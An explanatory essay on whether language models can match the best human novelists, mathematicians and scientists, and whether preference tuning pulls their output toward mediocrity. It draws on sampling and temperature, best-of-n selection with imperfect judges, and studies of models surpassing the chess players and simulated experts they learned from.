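# Can language models produce work at the highest human level, and does training on human feedback pull them toward mediocrity?

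## The two claims, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, from encyclopedias and novels to forum arguments and shopping pages, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are built this way. People disagree about how good the work of such programs can get. Some expect it to match that of the best human novelists, mathematicians and scientists. Others think something in how the programs learn keeps their work mediocre.

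A short version of the dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI. On 12 April 2023 a user called dr_s posted a question there, "Goals of model vs. goals of simulacra?", which drew a handful of comments. "Simulacra" is the forum's word for the characters and authors that a language model writes as. The word is part of simulator theory, a way of looking at these models that became popular after the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators" in September 2022. According to LessWrong's *Simulator Theory*, a model that has learned from a large body of text simulates, more or less faithfully, the process that produced the text. That process is mostly people writing.

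The sceptical side in the comments compared simulacra to fictional characters, who can be at best as clever as their author and are probably a bit less so. The hopeful side answered that the "author" here is roughly everyone who ever wrote anything. An average prompt will call up an average writer, but a large enough model should also contain a writer capable of great novels and high-level physics papers. The sceptical side replied that the training text has too little Tolstoy and Melville for a model to extrapolate from, and far too much internet chatter. It added that the hard part of science is developing the theory, and that models seemed bad at logic and mathematics (a fair remark in April 2023, but badly out of date by 2026). It concluded that a model can't consistently produce work at the top of the human range and by default falls back toward mediocrity. But it conceded that the cause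 might be reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly, and that a model trained only to predict text might not have the problem.

That concession splits the complaint into two claims. A model's *ceiling* is the best work it can produce under any prompt and in any number of tries. The ceiling claim is that the training text sets this ceiling below the best human work. This has some surface plausibility. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the average web page "so random and terrible" that he found it unclear how earlier models had learned anything. The tuning claim is that later training on human feedback pulls a model's output toward the average, whatever the model could do before. In this training, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it toward whatever the raters liked.

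Either claim can be true without the other. A model trained only on school essays and never tuned would write essays that vary about as much as the pupils' do, from clumsy to rather good, because no rater has pulled them toward the middle. If the ceiling claim is right, none of them would be a great essay, however many the model wrote. Suppose another model writes a superb story once in every 10,000 attempts, and its developers then tune it on the ratings of people who like familiar stories, which reduces the rate to once in ten million. Anyone who uses this model will get competent, forgettable fiction and may well blame the training text, although the tuning caused the change. The ceiling is still where it was, because someone with enough patience and a good enough judge could still get the superb story from the model.

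One dull story from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence for either claim. Better evidence comes from comparing a model before and after tuning, or from drawing a thousand answers where a normal user would draw one. The sceptic's word "consistently" also matters, because a model that writes one great page in a thousand can do great work but doesn't do it consistently.

### Predicting the next piece of text

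The first stage of training is *pretraining*. Software splits a collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

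Suppose the collection holds many sentences that begin "The sea was", and that 60% of them continue with "calm", 30% with "rough" and 10% with "silver". With nothing else to go on, the model predicts best if it assigns exactly those probabilities. In pretraining, then, a model learns a spread of possible continuations, including rare ones at roughly their true frequency. It doesn't blend them into an average, so people are wrong about pretraining when they describe a language model as the average of the internet.

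Predicting text well takes more than counting words. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the example of a story in which Linda asks her friend David for a job reference, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months. To continue the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and believes, and of what the story's author is trying to do. The researchers compared a pretrained model to an author who has to work out the characters' psychology.

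This stage produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given the line "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", it might add a word limit and a due date, because such lines often appear in lists of homework assignments in the training text.

### Sampling and temperature

To turn a model's probabilities into text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can give different answers.

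*Temperature* is a setting that makes the choices more random when it is high and more predictable when it is low. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they stand. At 0.5 it squares each of them and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%, which favours the words that were already ahead. At 2 it takes square roots instead, which brings the words closer together. For the sentence about the sea, after rounding:

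| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| rough | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| silver | 2% | 10% | 19% |

As the temperature nears zero, the program picks "calm" every time.

These differences multiply over several words. Suppose a poem depends on five choices like this one, each with the same odds, and needs the 10% word every time. At temperature 1, the model picks all five about once in 100,000 attempts. At 0.5, it does so about once in 200 million. A low temperature can therefore make a model's writing look safe and samey even without training on human feedback, so a fair test of the tuning claim has to hold the temperature fixed. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are wrong at any given point. A high temperature makes the wrong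 tokens more likely along with those like "silver", and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

### How a prompt selects an author

The hopeful side of the LessWrong exchange relied on the idea that different prompts make a model write like different authors. The training text comes from many kinds of author, and a prompt fits some kinds better than others. A good predictor weights each kind by how common it is and how well the text so far fits it, then predicts a mixture of what they would write next.

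Suppose one page in 1,000 was written by an expert physicist, and a prompt opens with a paragraph that such a physicist is 2,000 times more likely to write than anyone else. The odds that a physicist wrote it are then about two to one, so a perfect predictor would continue as a physicist about two times in three. With a vague prompt, it would do so about once in 1,000. This describes only the output. It doesn't explain how the network produces that output, or require the network to contain separate authors.

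Prompts do have this sort of effect in practice. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* gives an example from janus, who found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program running a sort command. The model did worse when simply asked to sort the list, possibly because the request led it to imitate a person sorting by hand and making mistakes. It had the ability in both cases, but only the Python prompt brought it out. Another common trick is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, because the model will often continue the pattern. One participant in the LessWrong exchange wanted to try something similar for quality, by giving a model a ranked list of works and asking for a new one that would rank high.

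The argument that gets from sorting a list to writing *Moby-Dick* has a gap, though. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (February 2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a system can be very good at prediction and still very bad at generating plausible text. A model predicting a great novel is given the real author's words up to each point, and most of the next words are easy, so it can score well while missing the few choices that make the page worth reading. When it writes by itself, it has only its own words to build on, and an early clumsy sentence is evidence that the author writes clumsily. This doesn't establish a ceiling, but it means that nobody can infer from a model's skill at predicting Melville that it could write like him, and that one has to look at what models actually write.

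### From base model to assistant

*Post-training* is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining, and the result is a *tuned model*. Nearly everyone with an opinion about AI writing has based it on tuned models.

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT. The model learns to imitate example answers, using the same next-token method as in pretraining but a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. According to *ChatGPT is awesome and scary*, a blog post that draws on OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the AI assistant, then trained an initial model on them. After SFT, the model answers requests in a style learned from the people who wrote the examples. If they wrote bland prose, the model can become bland at this stage, before anybody has rated anything. That blandness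 would come from tuning but not from ratings, so it wouldn't support the tuning claim as stated.

Next, people rate the model's outputs. In ChatGPT's case, trainers ranked several outputs from best to worst. Judging is easier than writing, and a trainer who couldn't write a decent sonnet may still know which of two is better. Rankings can therefore in principle train a model to write better than the people who wrote its examples, but only in ways the raters notice. If the raters see no difference between a good story and a great one, or find the great one slightly odd, the model will learn that judgement.

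People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to do it. The reward model, often a modified copy of the first, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts it on the human comparisons until, in each pair, the answer that people preferred tends to score higher. It can then score answers that no person has seen, including kinds of answer for which it predicts human preferences poorly.

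In *RLHF*, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward strange text that the reward model overrates. The exact form of the penalty considerably affects how much RLHF narrows the output.

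*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, uses the same kind of comparisons but without a reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model's probabilities. RLHF, DPO and related methods are together called *preference tuning*. The tuning claim applies to all of them, since they all learn from somebody's judgement of which answer is better.

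A base model can imitate a physicist, a bored teenager or a sort command, depending on the prompt, while a tuned model answers nearly everything as one character, the helpful assistant. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the combination of GPT and RLHF as "a simulator successfully simulating an agent". On this view, the tuning claim depends on how well that one character writes, and whether a user can still get the model to write as the others.

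The remaining method, *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, or RLVR, trains the model on problems where a program can decide whether the result is right, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No rater is involved, so a preference for familiar prose can't affect the result, and an ugly or unheard-of solution earns full marks as long as it works. No program can check a short story in this way, but developers often use RLVR and preference tuning on the same model, which may then have learned its mathematics from a checker and its prose style from people's preferences.

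## Average quality, best quality and variety are different things

Someone who calls a model's stories mediocre may mean that the typical story is weak, that the model never writes an excellent one, or that its stories are all alike. A model can have one of these faults without the others. For instance, the imaginary model trained only on school essays never writes anything excellent, but its essays vary a good deal.

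Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times and each answer gets a quality score. The *average quality* is the mean of those scores, which is what a user who asks once should expect. The *best of n* is the highest score among n answers. Nobody can measure the *ceiling* directly, because there is always another prompt to try. An experiment can only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the best answer so far.

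*Reliability* is the share of answers that meet a chosen standard, which is roughly what the LessWrong sceptic meant by "consistently". A model that writes a publishable story nine times in ten is reliable by that standard, but it may still almost always fall short of a higher one.

*Variety* is how much the answers differ from each other, whatever their quality. Ten well-written stories in which the lighthouse keeper turns out to be a ghost have little variety. Originality is separate, because it depends on how the answers compare with work from elsewhere. A thousand versions of one new idea would be original but have little variety.

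*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that MBA students came up with in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The ideas were for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 produced half of its ideas after being given six successful ideas from earlier classes as examples. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3% for its ideas with them. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

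Neither the average quality of GPT-4's ideas nor the quality of its best ones was low compared with the students', but its ideas were more alike. To measure this, the researchers used software that turns each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. By this measure, an adjustable book holder is close to an adjustable laptop stand and far from a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The quality of GPT-4's ideas still varied about as much as the quality of the students' ideas, so ideas can resemble each other in subject and still range from poor to excellent.

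### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

For some purposes only the best answer matters. A film studio that reads several hundred plot summaries can throw most of them away. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2009) argues that the quality of the idea a group picks depends on four things: the average quality of its ideas, how many it has, how widely they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell which are good. The paper compares a pool in which every idea rates 5 out of 10 with a pool in which half rate 9 and half rate 1. Both pools average 5, but anyone who can recognise a good idea gets a 9 from the second.

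The equivalent for language models is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n answers to a prompt, having a judge score them, and keeping the highest-scoring one. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a program that checks answers.

In this invented example, a base model's answers have an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, while a tuned model's have an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of the base model's answers fall between 35 and 65, and about two thirds of the tuned model's fall between 60 and 70. A user who asks once should prefer the tuned model, which is 15 points better on average.

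With more draws and a perfect judge, the expected quality of the best answer is

average + standard deviation × m,

where m is the expected highest value among n draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws m is about 1.54, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which tabulates these values. The base model's best of ten is then 50 + 15 × 1.54 = 73.1, and the tuned model's is 65 + 5 × 1.54 = 72.7, so the two are about equal. For a thousand draws m is about 3.24, by a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The base model's best is now about 99 and the tuned model's about 81.

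In practice, a narrow spread can look much like a ceiling, even though neither model's bell curve in this illustration has an upper limit. The base model produces an answer scoring 95 or better about once in 740 tries, and the tuned model about once in a billion.

### The same draws with a weaker judge

Now suppose the judge is poor, and its scores correlate only 0.3 with true quality. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect judge, and 0 would mean that the scores have nothing to do with quality.) The answer with the highest score out of a thousand is probably somewhat better than average, but it also probably benefited from an unusually lucky error by the judge. The regression formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) implies that the expected true quality of the chosen answer is

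average + correlation × standard deviation × m.

| Answers drawn | Base model, perfect judge | Tuned model, perfect judge | Base model, weak judge | Tuned model, weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 56.9 | 67.3 |
| 1,000 | 98.6 | 81.2 | 64.6 | 69.9 |

With the weak judge, the tuned model is still ahead after a thousand draws. The base model catches up only when m reaches 5, which takes about two million draws. It produces excellent answers long before that, but the judge can't identify them.

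For these two models, the base model wins when the correlation multiplied by m is more than 1.5, which is the gap between their averages (15) divided by the gap between their standard deviations (10). With ten draws, the base model barely wins even with a perfect judge. With a thousand draws, it wins if the correlation is above about 0.46.

The figure of two million draws assumes that the judge's scores correlate equally well with quality for both models, which favors the tuned model. If the judge instead made errors of the same size on both, the tuned model's answers would be harder to rank because they differ less. The base model would then catch up after about 7,000 draws, though it would still be behind at a thousand.

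The illustration also assumes that each answer is a new attempt, so the quality of the best answer depends on how much the answers vary in content as well as in quality. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers had a model generate many research ideas so that they could rank them and keep the best, but the model increasingly repeated itself. If only 50 of the base model's thousand answers were distinct, the expected score of the best answer, chosen by a perfect judge, would fall from about 99 to about 84.

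The judge's errors here are random, so they slow the search down, but more draws still help a little. A judge with a consistent wrong preference is worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that as researchers selected more strongly for a reward model's score, true quality eventually began to fall. Purely random errors of this simple kind can't explain that decline.

### Where a program can check quality, and where people have to judge it

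The value of variety therefore depends on being able to recognise good work. In some fields this is easy. For example, a proof-checking program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so someone can generate a million attempted proofs and keep one that passes. The average quality of the attempts affects only how much computing this takes.

Software is a little harder because programmers usually check code with tests, and wrong code sometimes passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took model-written programs that had passed a standard set of tests and ran them on a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited tries, because too many of their programs that passed the standard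 tests were wrong.

When good answers are rare, most of the answers that pass a test can be wrong, even if the test makes few mistakes. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 tries, and a test passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. Out of 100,000 answers, the test will pass 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right only about 9% of the time. Drawing more answers doesn't change this percentage. Repeating the test helps less than one might hope, because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a judge that wrongly passes an answer once tends to pass it again, and that other judges tend to pass it too.

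Results about what a model *can* produce need careful reading. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) distinguishes between having a right answer somewhere among many samples and being able to pick it out. Reward models and majority votes fell well short of a perfect judge at picking it out, and majority voting never selects a right answer that is rare among the samples.

In fiction, quality rests on taste, so the judge has to be a reader, or a model that has learned from readers. How good are these judges? The evidence is mixed:

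- In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), pairs of computer science PhD students scored poetry, short stories and practical puzzles. Their scores correlated between 0.70 and 0.78, and an AI judge's scores correlated between 0.53 and 0.62 with the students' average.
- In *RAVEL* (2026), people with training in writing agreed even better, at 0.87, when they scored AI-written texts.
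- In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three student raters agreed well about which sets of five-sentence stories were more creative, but slightly worse than chance about which were of higher quality. They overlapped on only 14 prompts, so this last result may be a fluke.

Most of these correlations are far above 0.3, so the weak judge in the illustration looks like a pessimistic assumption. But readers can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Adding readers averages out individual quirks but not a shared bias. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculated that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

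Agreement is also easier to reach when some of the texts are plainly bad. Telling a competent story from an excellent one is harder, and most AI judges tested in 2025 did poorly at it. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and the M-A-P group collected 1,800 pairs of texts in which trained annotators preferred one to the other, although both were grammatical, accurate and of similar length. Standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time and general-purpose language models 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. One reward model that wrote out its reasoning first reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so a machine can do the task, but two similar models reached only 50% to 63%.

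Research is only partly checkable, since a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving. According to Arbuzov, when NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals and agreed only 53% of the time before discussing them. *TASTE* estimates human agreement at 77% when only confident judgements and pairs with a large gap in scores are kept. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time.

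### What "the highest human level" could mean

Both claims in the dispute also depend on which people a model has to match. Beating an average person is a weak test in fields that most people have never tried. Beating trained professionals is much harder, and matching work that lasts is harder still.

| Field | Above an average person | Above trained professionals | Equal to work that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
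| Fiction | A better story than most adults would write | Skilled readers prefer it to stories by published authors | People still read it decades later |
| Mathematics | Correct answers to exam problems | New theorems that a good journal would publish | The solution of a problem that long defeated experts, or a method that others go on using |
| Science | A correct account of known results | A new finding that holds up when others repeat the work | A theory that changes the field and survives later tests |

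The people in the LessWrong exchange had the last column in mind when they brought up Tolstoy and Melville. Most experiments test for a lower standard. Terwiesch and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-4 with students on a course. The annotators in *Beyond Correctness* scored texts on a four-point scale. The top grade was for creative work fit to publish, and the next was for "competent" but predictable writing. That scale can detect mediocrity in the ordinary sense, but a decent magazine story and *Moby-Dick* would both get the top grade.

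Mathematics partly avoids this problem. If a problem has defeated experts for decades, a model's proof, once checked, immediately shows that the model has done something they couldn't, even if it takes years to find out whether the method is useful elsewhere. Fiction has no such test. *Moby-Dick* sold badly when it came out in 1851 and gained its present reputation only in the 1920s, some thirty years after Melville's death. A panel of readers in 1851 might well have preferred a competent sea story, and a panel today could make the same mistake about a model's work.

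## The argument that a model cannot surpass the people it learned from

People often defend the ceiling claim without looking at anything a model has written. Their argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text.
2. People wrote that text.
3. A perfect imitator does no better than the people it imitates.
4. So a model's best work can't be better than the best human work.

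*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post, rejects this argument but first explains why it sounds convincing. ("GPT-N" means some future model in OpenAI's GPT series.) Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no web page contains it, and a model can predict web pages without knowing it. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician has found. The argument is still common, according to *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 blog post whose author admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

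Two leading researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton, hold a more careful version of this argument. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that they think AI systems will soon have learned most of what human data can teach them in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that they want the systems to learn from experience instead. They object to imitation, so their argument doesn't apply to RLVR, which rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone has written it down.

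Even if the argument is sound, it limits a model only to the best human level, and a model at that level could write another *Moby-Dick*. The sceptics on LessWrong wanted to show more than this. To show that models will be mediocre, a sceptic also needs a reason why an imitator would do worse than its best sources. There is one, but it depends on how the model picks its words.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

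Pretraining trains a model to put high probability on the word that actually came next, which is harder than producing text that sounds right. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes, such as "10403, 101, 103". Whoever made the list only had to multiply 101 by 103. A model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 10403 to predict the primes. This becomes hopeless with much larger primes, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage it. But a model that could do it would predict the page better, so training still rewards further skill after the model is as capable as the page's author.

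*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses a medical example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case notes on a new disease they don't understand. They only have to record that a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A model that reads as far as the cough and correctly predicts the fever has learned something about the disease that the doctors may not know.

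In both examples, the prediction would be useful to the person who wrote the text, but predictions often aren't. Yudkowsky also describes an actress who knows a man so well that she can predict his mistakes and play them on stage. She may be far cleverer than he is, but the audience still hears his mistakes. Similarly, a model that predicts clumsy prose very well will produce clumsy prose when a prompt calls for it.

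Commenters on Yudkowsky's post distinguish what training rewards from what a model learns. Perfect prediction of the internet would take superhuman intelligence, but no real model comes close to it, and a model's limits depend on its size and design. People also face tasks that they could always do better. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes a related comparison with the brain, which can be described as predicting its next sensory input. No one could infer from that description how well a person can write or do mathematics.

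Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built an online game to measure how well people predict the next token, the task language models are trained to do. A player saw part of a web page and guessed the next token. The game then showed the right answer and asked for the token after that. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right. A model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they still scored only 26% to 32%.

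A second game tested whether people could judge probabilities, since models have to do more than pick the most likely token. Fifty-four players saw two candidate tokens and gave the odds that each was the real one. They again did worse than small models, but this result is less reliable because the game allowed only eleven possible answers, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating precise odds.

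The comparison is somewhat unfair to people in other ways. Many tokens are fragments of words, which are awkward to guess, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Fabien Roger later commented under the original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, that its first results were slightly overstated. He remained confident that people do worse than even the smallest models in practical use. Other commenters objected that nobody has trained for years at predicting tokens, as professionals do at Go, and that a person's brain may predict words better than the person can report.

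The poor writing of these small models matters more for the ceiling claim. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could beat people at predicting text but not at writing a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that prediction requires estimating how common each plausible continuation is, while writing requires only one that works. Learning how newspapers format dates or which surnames are common in Ohio can improve a model's predictions without improving its stories. Still, the game shows that models can surpass people at the task they are trained on.

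A commenter on the original post noted that if the task is to produce what X produces, X is the best at it by definition. For example, if the task is to write what Melville would have written, a better book than *Moby-Dick* counts as a failed imitation. The argument is true in this sense but useless, because readers want good books and don't care how closely they match Melville's.

### People typed the text, but they didn't work all of it out

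The internet contains many games between chess programs such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any person. Stockfish chose its moves, even if a person typed or posted them. To predict these games well, a model would have to learn to play at Stockfish's level. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* claims only that learning from text written by people doesn't rule this out, not that any model has done it.

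Commenters also cite the results sections of scientific papers and records of stock prices as examples. Scientists wouldn't need to run an experiment if they could predict its results. A model that learns from enough results may therefore pick up regularities that none of the scientists noticed.

A commenter on another forum post, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, imagined training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and then asking it for papers from 2020. The post's author replied that no amount of intelligence would let a model describe a species of bacteria that nobody had found yet. It might write convincing fiction instead. Another commenter brought up Darwin, who saw an orchid with an unusually deep flower and correctly deduced that a moth with a very long tongue must exist. A model that learns only from existing text can at most make discoveries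 that follow from facts already on record, not those that need a new observation.

This objection is much stronger for science and chess than for fiction. Training text includes the results of experiments and superhuman chess moves from Stockfish, but no novels better than the ones people write. If the argument is wrong about fiction, it must be wrong for a different reason.

### How an average of players can beat every player

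Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first prove that the sceptics are right about plain imitation. Suppose three chess players find the best move 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and a model learns from equal numbers of their moves. A perfect imitator plays like each of them a third of the time, so it finds the best move 60% of the time. In general, with k sources,

imitator's average quality = (quality of source 1 + … + quality of source k) ÷ k.

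An average can't exceed the highest number in it. Unless all the sources are equally good, the imitator does worse than the best one. This is the reason the sceptics needed, and it does predict mediocrity, at least in average quality. (The imitator still sometimes makes the best player's best moves.)

The proof assumes that the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move, as it does at temperature 1. At a low temperature, the model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which works like a vote among the players it learned from.

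Suppose five players are choosing between two moves. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one player's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of them are. Exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time, more often than any single player. With 25 such players the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 players about 98%.

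Now suppose a model learns from thousands of these players. In each position it gives the right move a probability of 60%, because that is how often the players chose it. At temperature 1, the model is right 60% of the time, like the players. At 0.5, it is right 69% of the time, and near zero it is right every time. No separate vote is needed, because the model's probabilities already reflect how often the players chose each move.

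Low temperature can help even a model trained on a single source surpass that source. If an excellent player occasionally makes a random slip, a model trained on that player's games will give the highest probability to the usual good move and can avoid the slips. This works only if the most common answer is better, on average, than the best source's answers.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned from the moves as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board or a list of rules. Each model learned only from games by players up to a certain rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points out of four. The researchers then estimated each model's own rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three weakened levels. A model lost a game if it couldn't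 produce a legal move in five tries.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No better than its best players |

The first model played about 500 points above the best player it had learned from. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about two percentage points on average, and the improvement came mostly from a few positions where it helped much more. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move. Different players make different mistakes, so the vote removes many of them.

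Zhang and colleagues think the third model didn't improve on its players because its data were too uniform. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players in the group rated up to 1,500 chose less varied moves than those in the weaker groups. Random mistakes may roughly account for the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but not for the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models, and such a small network, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1,500 on any data.

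Maia, an earlier chess program, showed the same effect by accident. Its developers designed it to play like a person. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), it learned from human games and played the move it predicted was most likely, without looking ahead. The weakest version learned from players rated around 1,100, but its recent ratings on Lichess are mostly around 1,550. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing it is like playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

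### Picking the right expert, and combining what experts know

The proof about plain imitation also assumes that every author is equally likely to have written any given passage. But lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. On an exam that is half medicine and half law, each scores 70%. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that imitates them also scores 70%. If each writes only about their own field, the model scores 90%, even without a low temperature.

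Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection* and the voting effect *skill denoising*. They add *skill generalization*, in which a model combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. To test all three, they took a large network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that a model couldn't already know the answers. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the network, had them write simple sentences about it, and trained language models on the sentences.

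In the denoising experiment, each simulated expert got only 20% of the facts right and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but did about as badly as the experts at temperature 1. A vote among the experts can pick the right answer even when most of them are wrong, because their wrong answers are spread over many names while their right answers are all the same.

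In the selection experiment, each expert had a few specialities, and some knew only 1% of the facts. The models still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects, as people often do on the internet.

Generalization, which required combining facts known to different experts, was harder. For example, a question might ask for the mother of a town's mayor when one expert knew who the mayor was and another knew the mayor's family. The models had learned nearly all the single facts and had practised on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, but they got only 34% of the new combinations right. A simple shortcut, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, got 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the models' score to 37%.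 Letting them write down the intermediate answer first, such as the mayor's name, raised it to more than 60%.

So a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them, though writing out the steps helps a lot. Combining knowledge this way can matter at the highest level. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* notes that the AI solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, applied an idea from a different subfield, though developers don't train such systems by imitation alone. A model might likewise combine one novelist's dialogue with another's plotting. The experiments with invented facts don't show whether the result would be good, because every question in them had a definite right answer. Abreu and colleagues also say that their three routes leave out "skill discovery", which presumably means finding an ability that none of the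 sources had.

### Shared mistakes and lost alternatives

Voting, like a panel of readers, removes only the errors that the participants don't share. If each of five players has a 30% chance of answering a trick question correctly, the majority will be right 16% of the time, less often than a single player would be. A model at a temperature near zero would give the popular wrong answer every time.

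Many human errors are like this. When a player makes a terrible move, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time, according to CSSLab (2020), the research group behind it. If blunders were purely random, nobody could predict them so well. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. Maia predicts that players keep choosing it until they reach a rating of about 1,500. A model trained on weaker players' games will probably choose it too, however many games its training data includes.

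Voting can therefore take a model only so far beyond the best people. To surpass the world's top chess players this way, a model would need games from many players near their level who make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Voting produces something closer to the consensus of a careful crowd, which is sometimes enough. For example, Zhang's team found that lower temperatures also helped language models answer factual questions about Wikipedia articles.

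*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* relies on the wisdom of crowds. In 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a fair, and the middle guess was 1,207 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. The post treats text in the same way, counting any departure from the likeliest word as noise that a model can remove. Commenters weren't convinced. One suggested that the departures are sometimes noise and sometimes creativity, and another mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible. The analogy is weaker for fiction, because a story can have many good endings rather than one correct answer.

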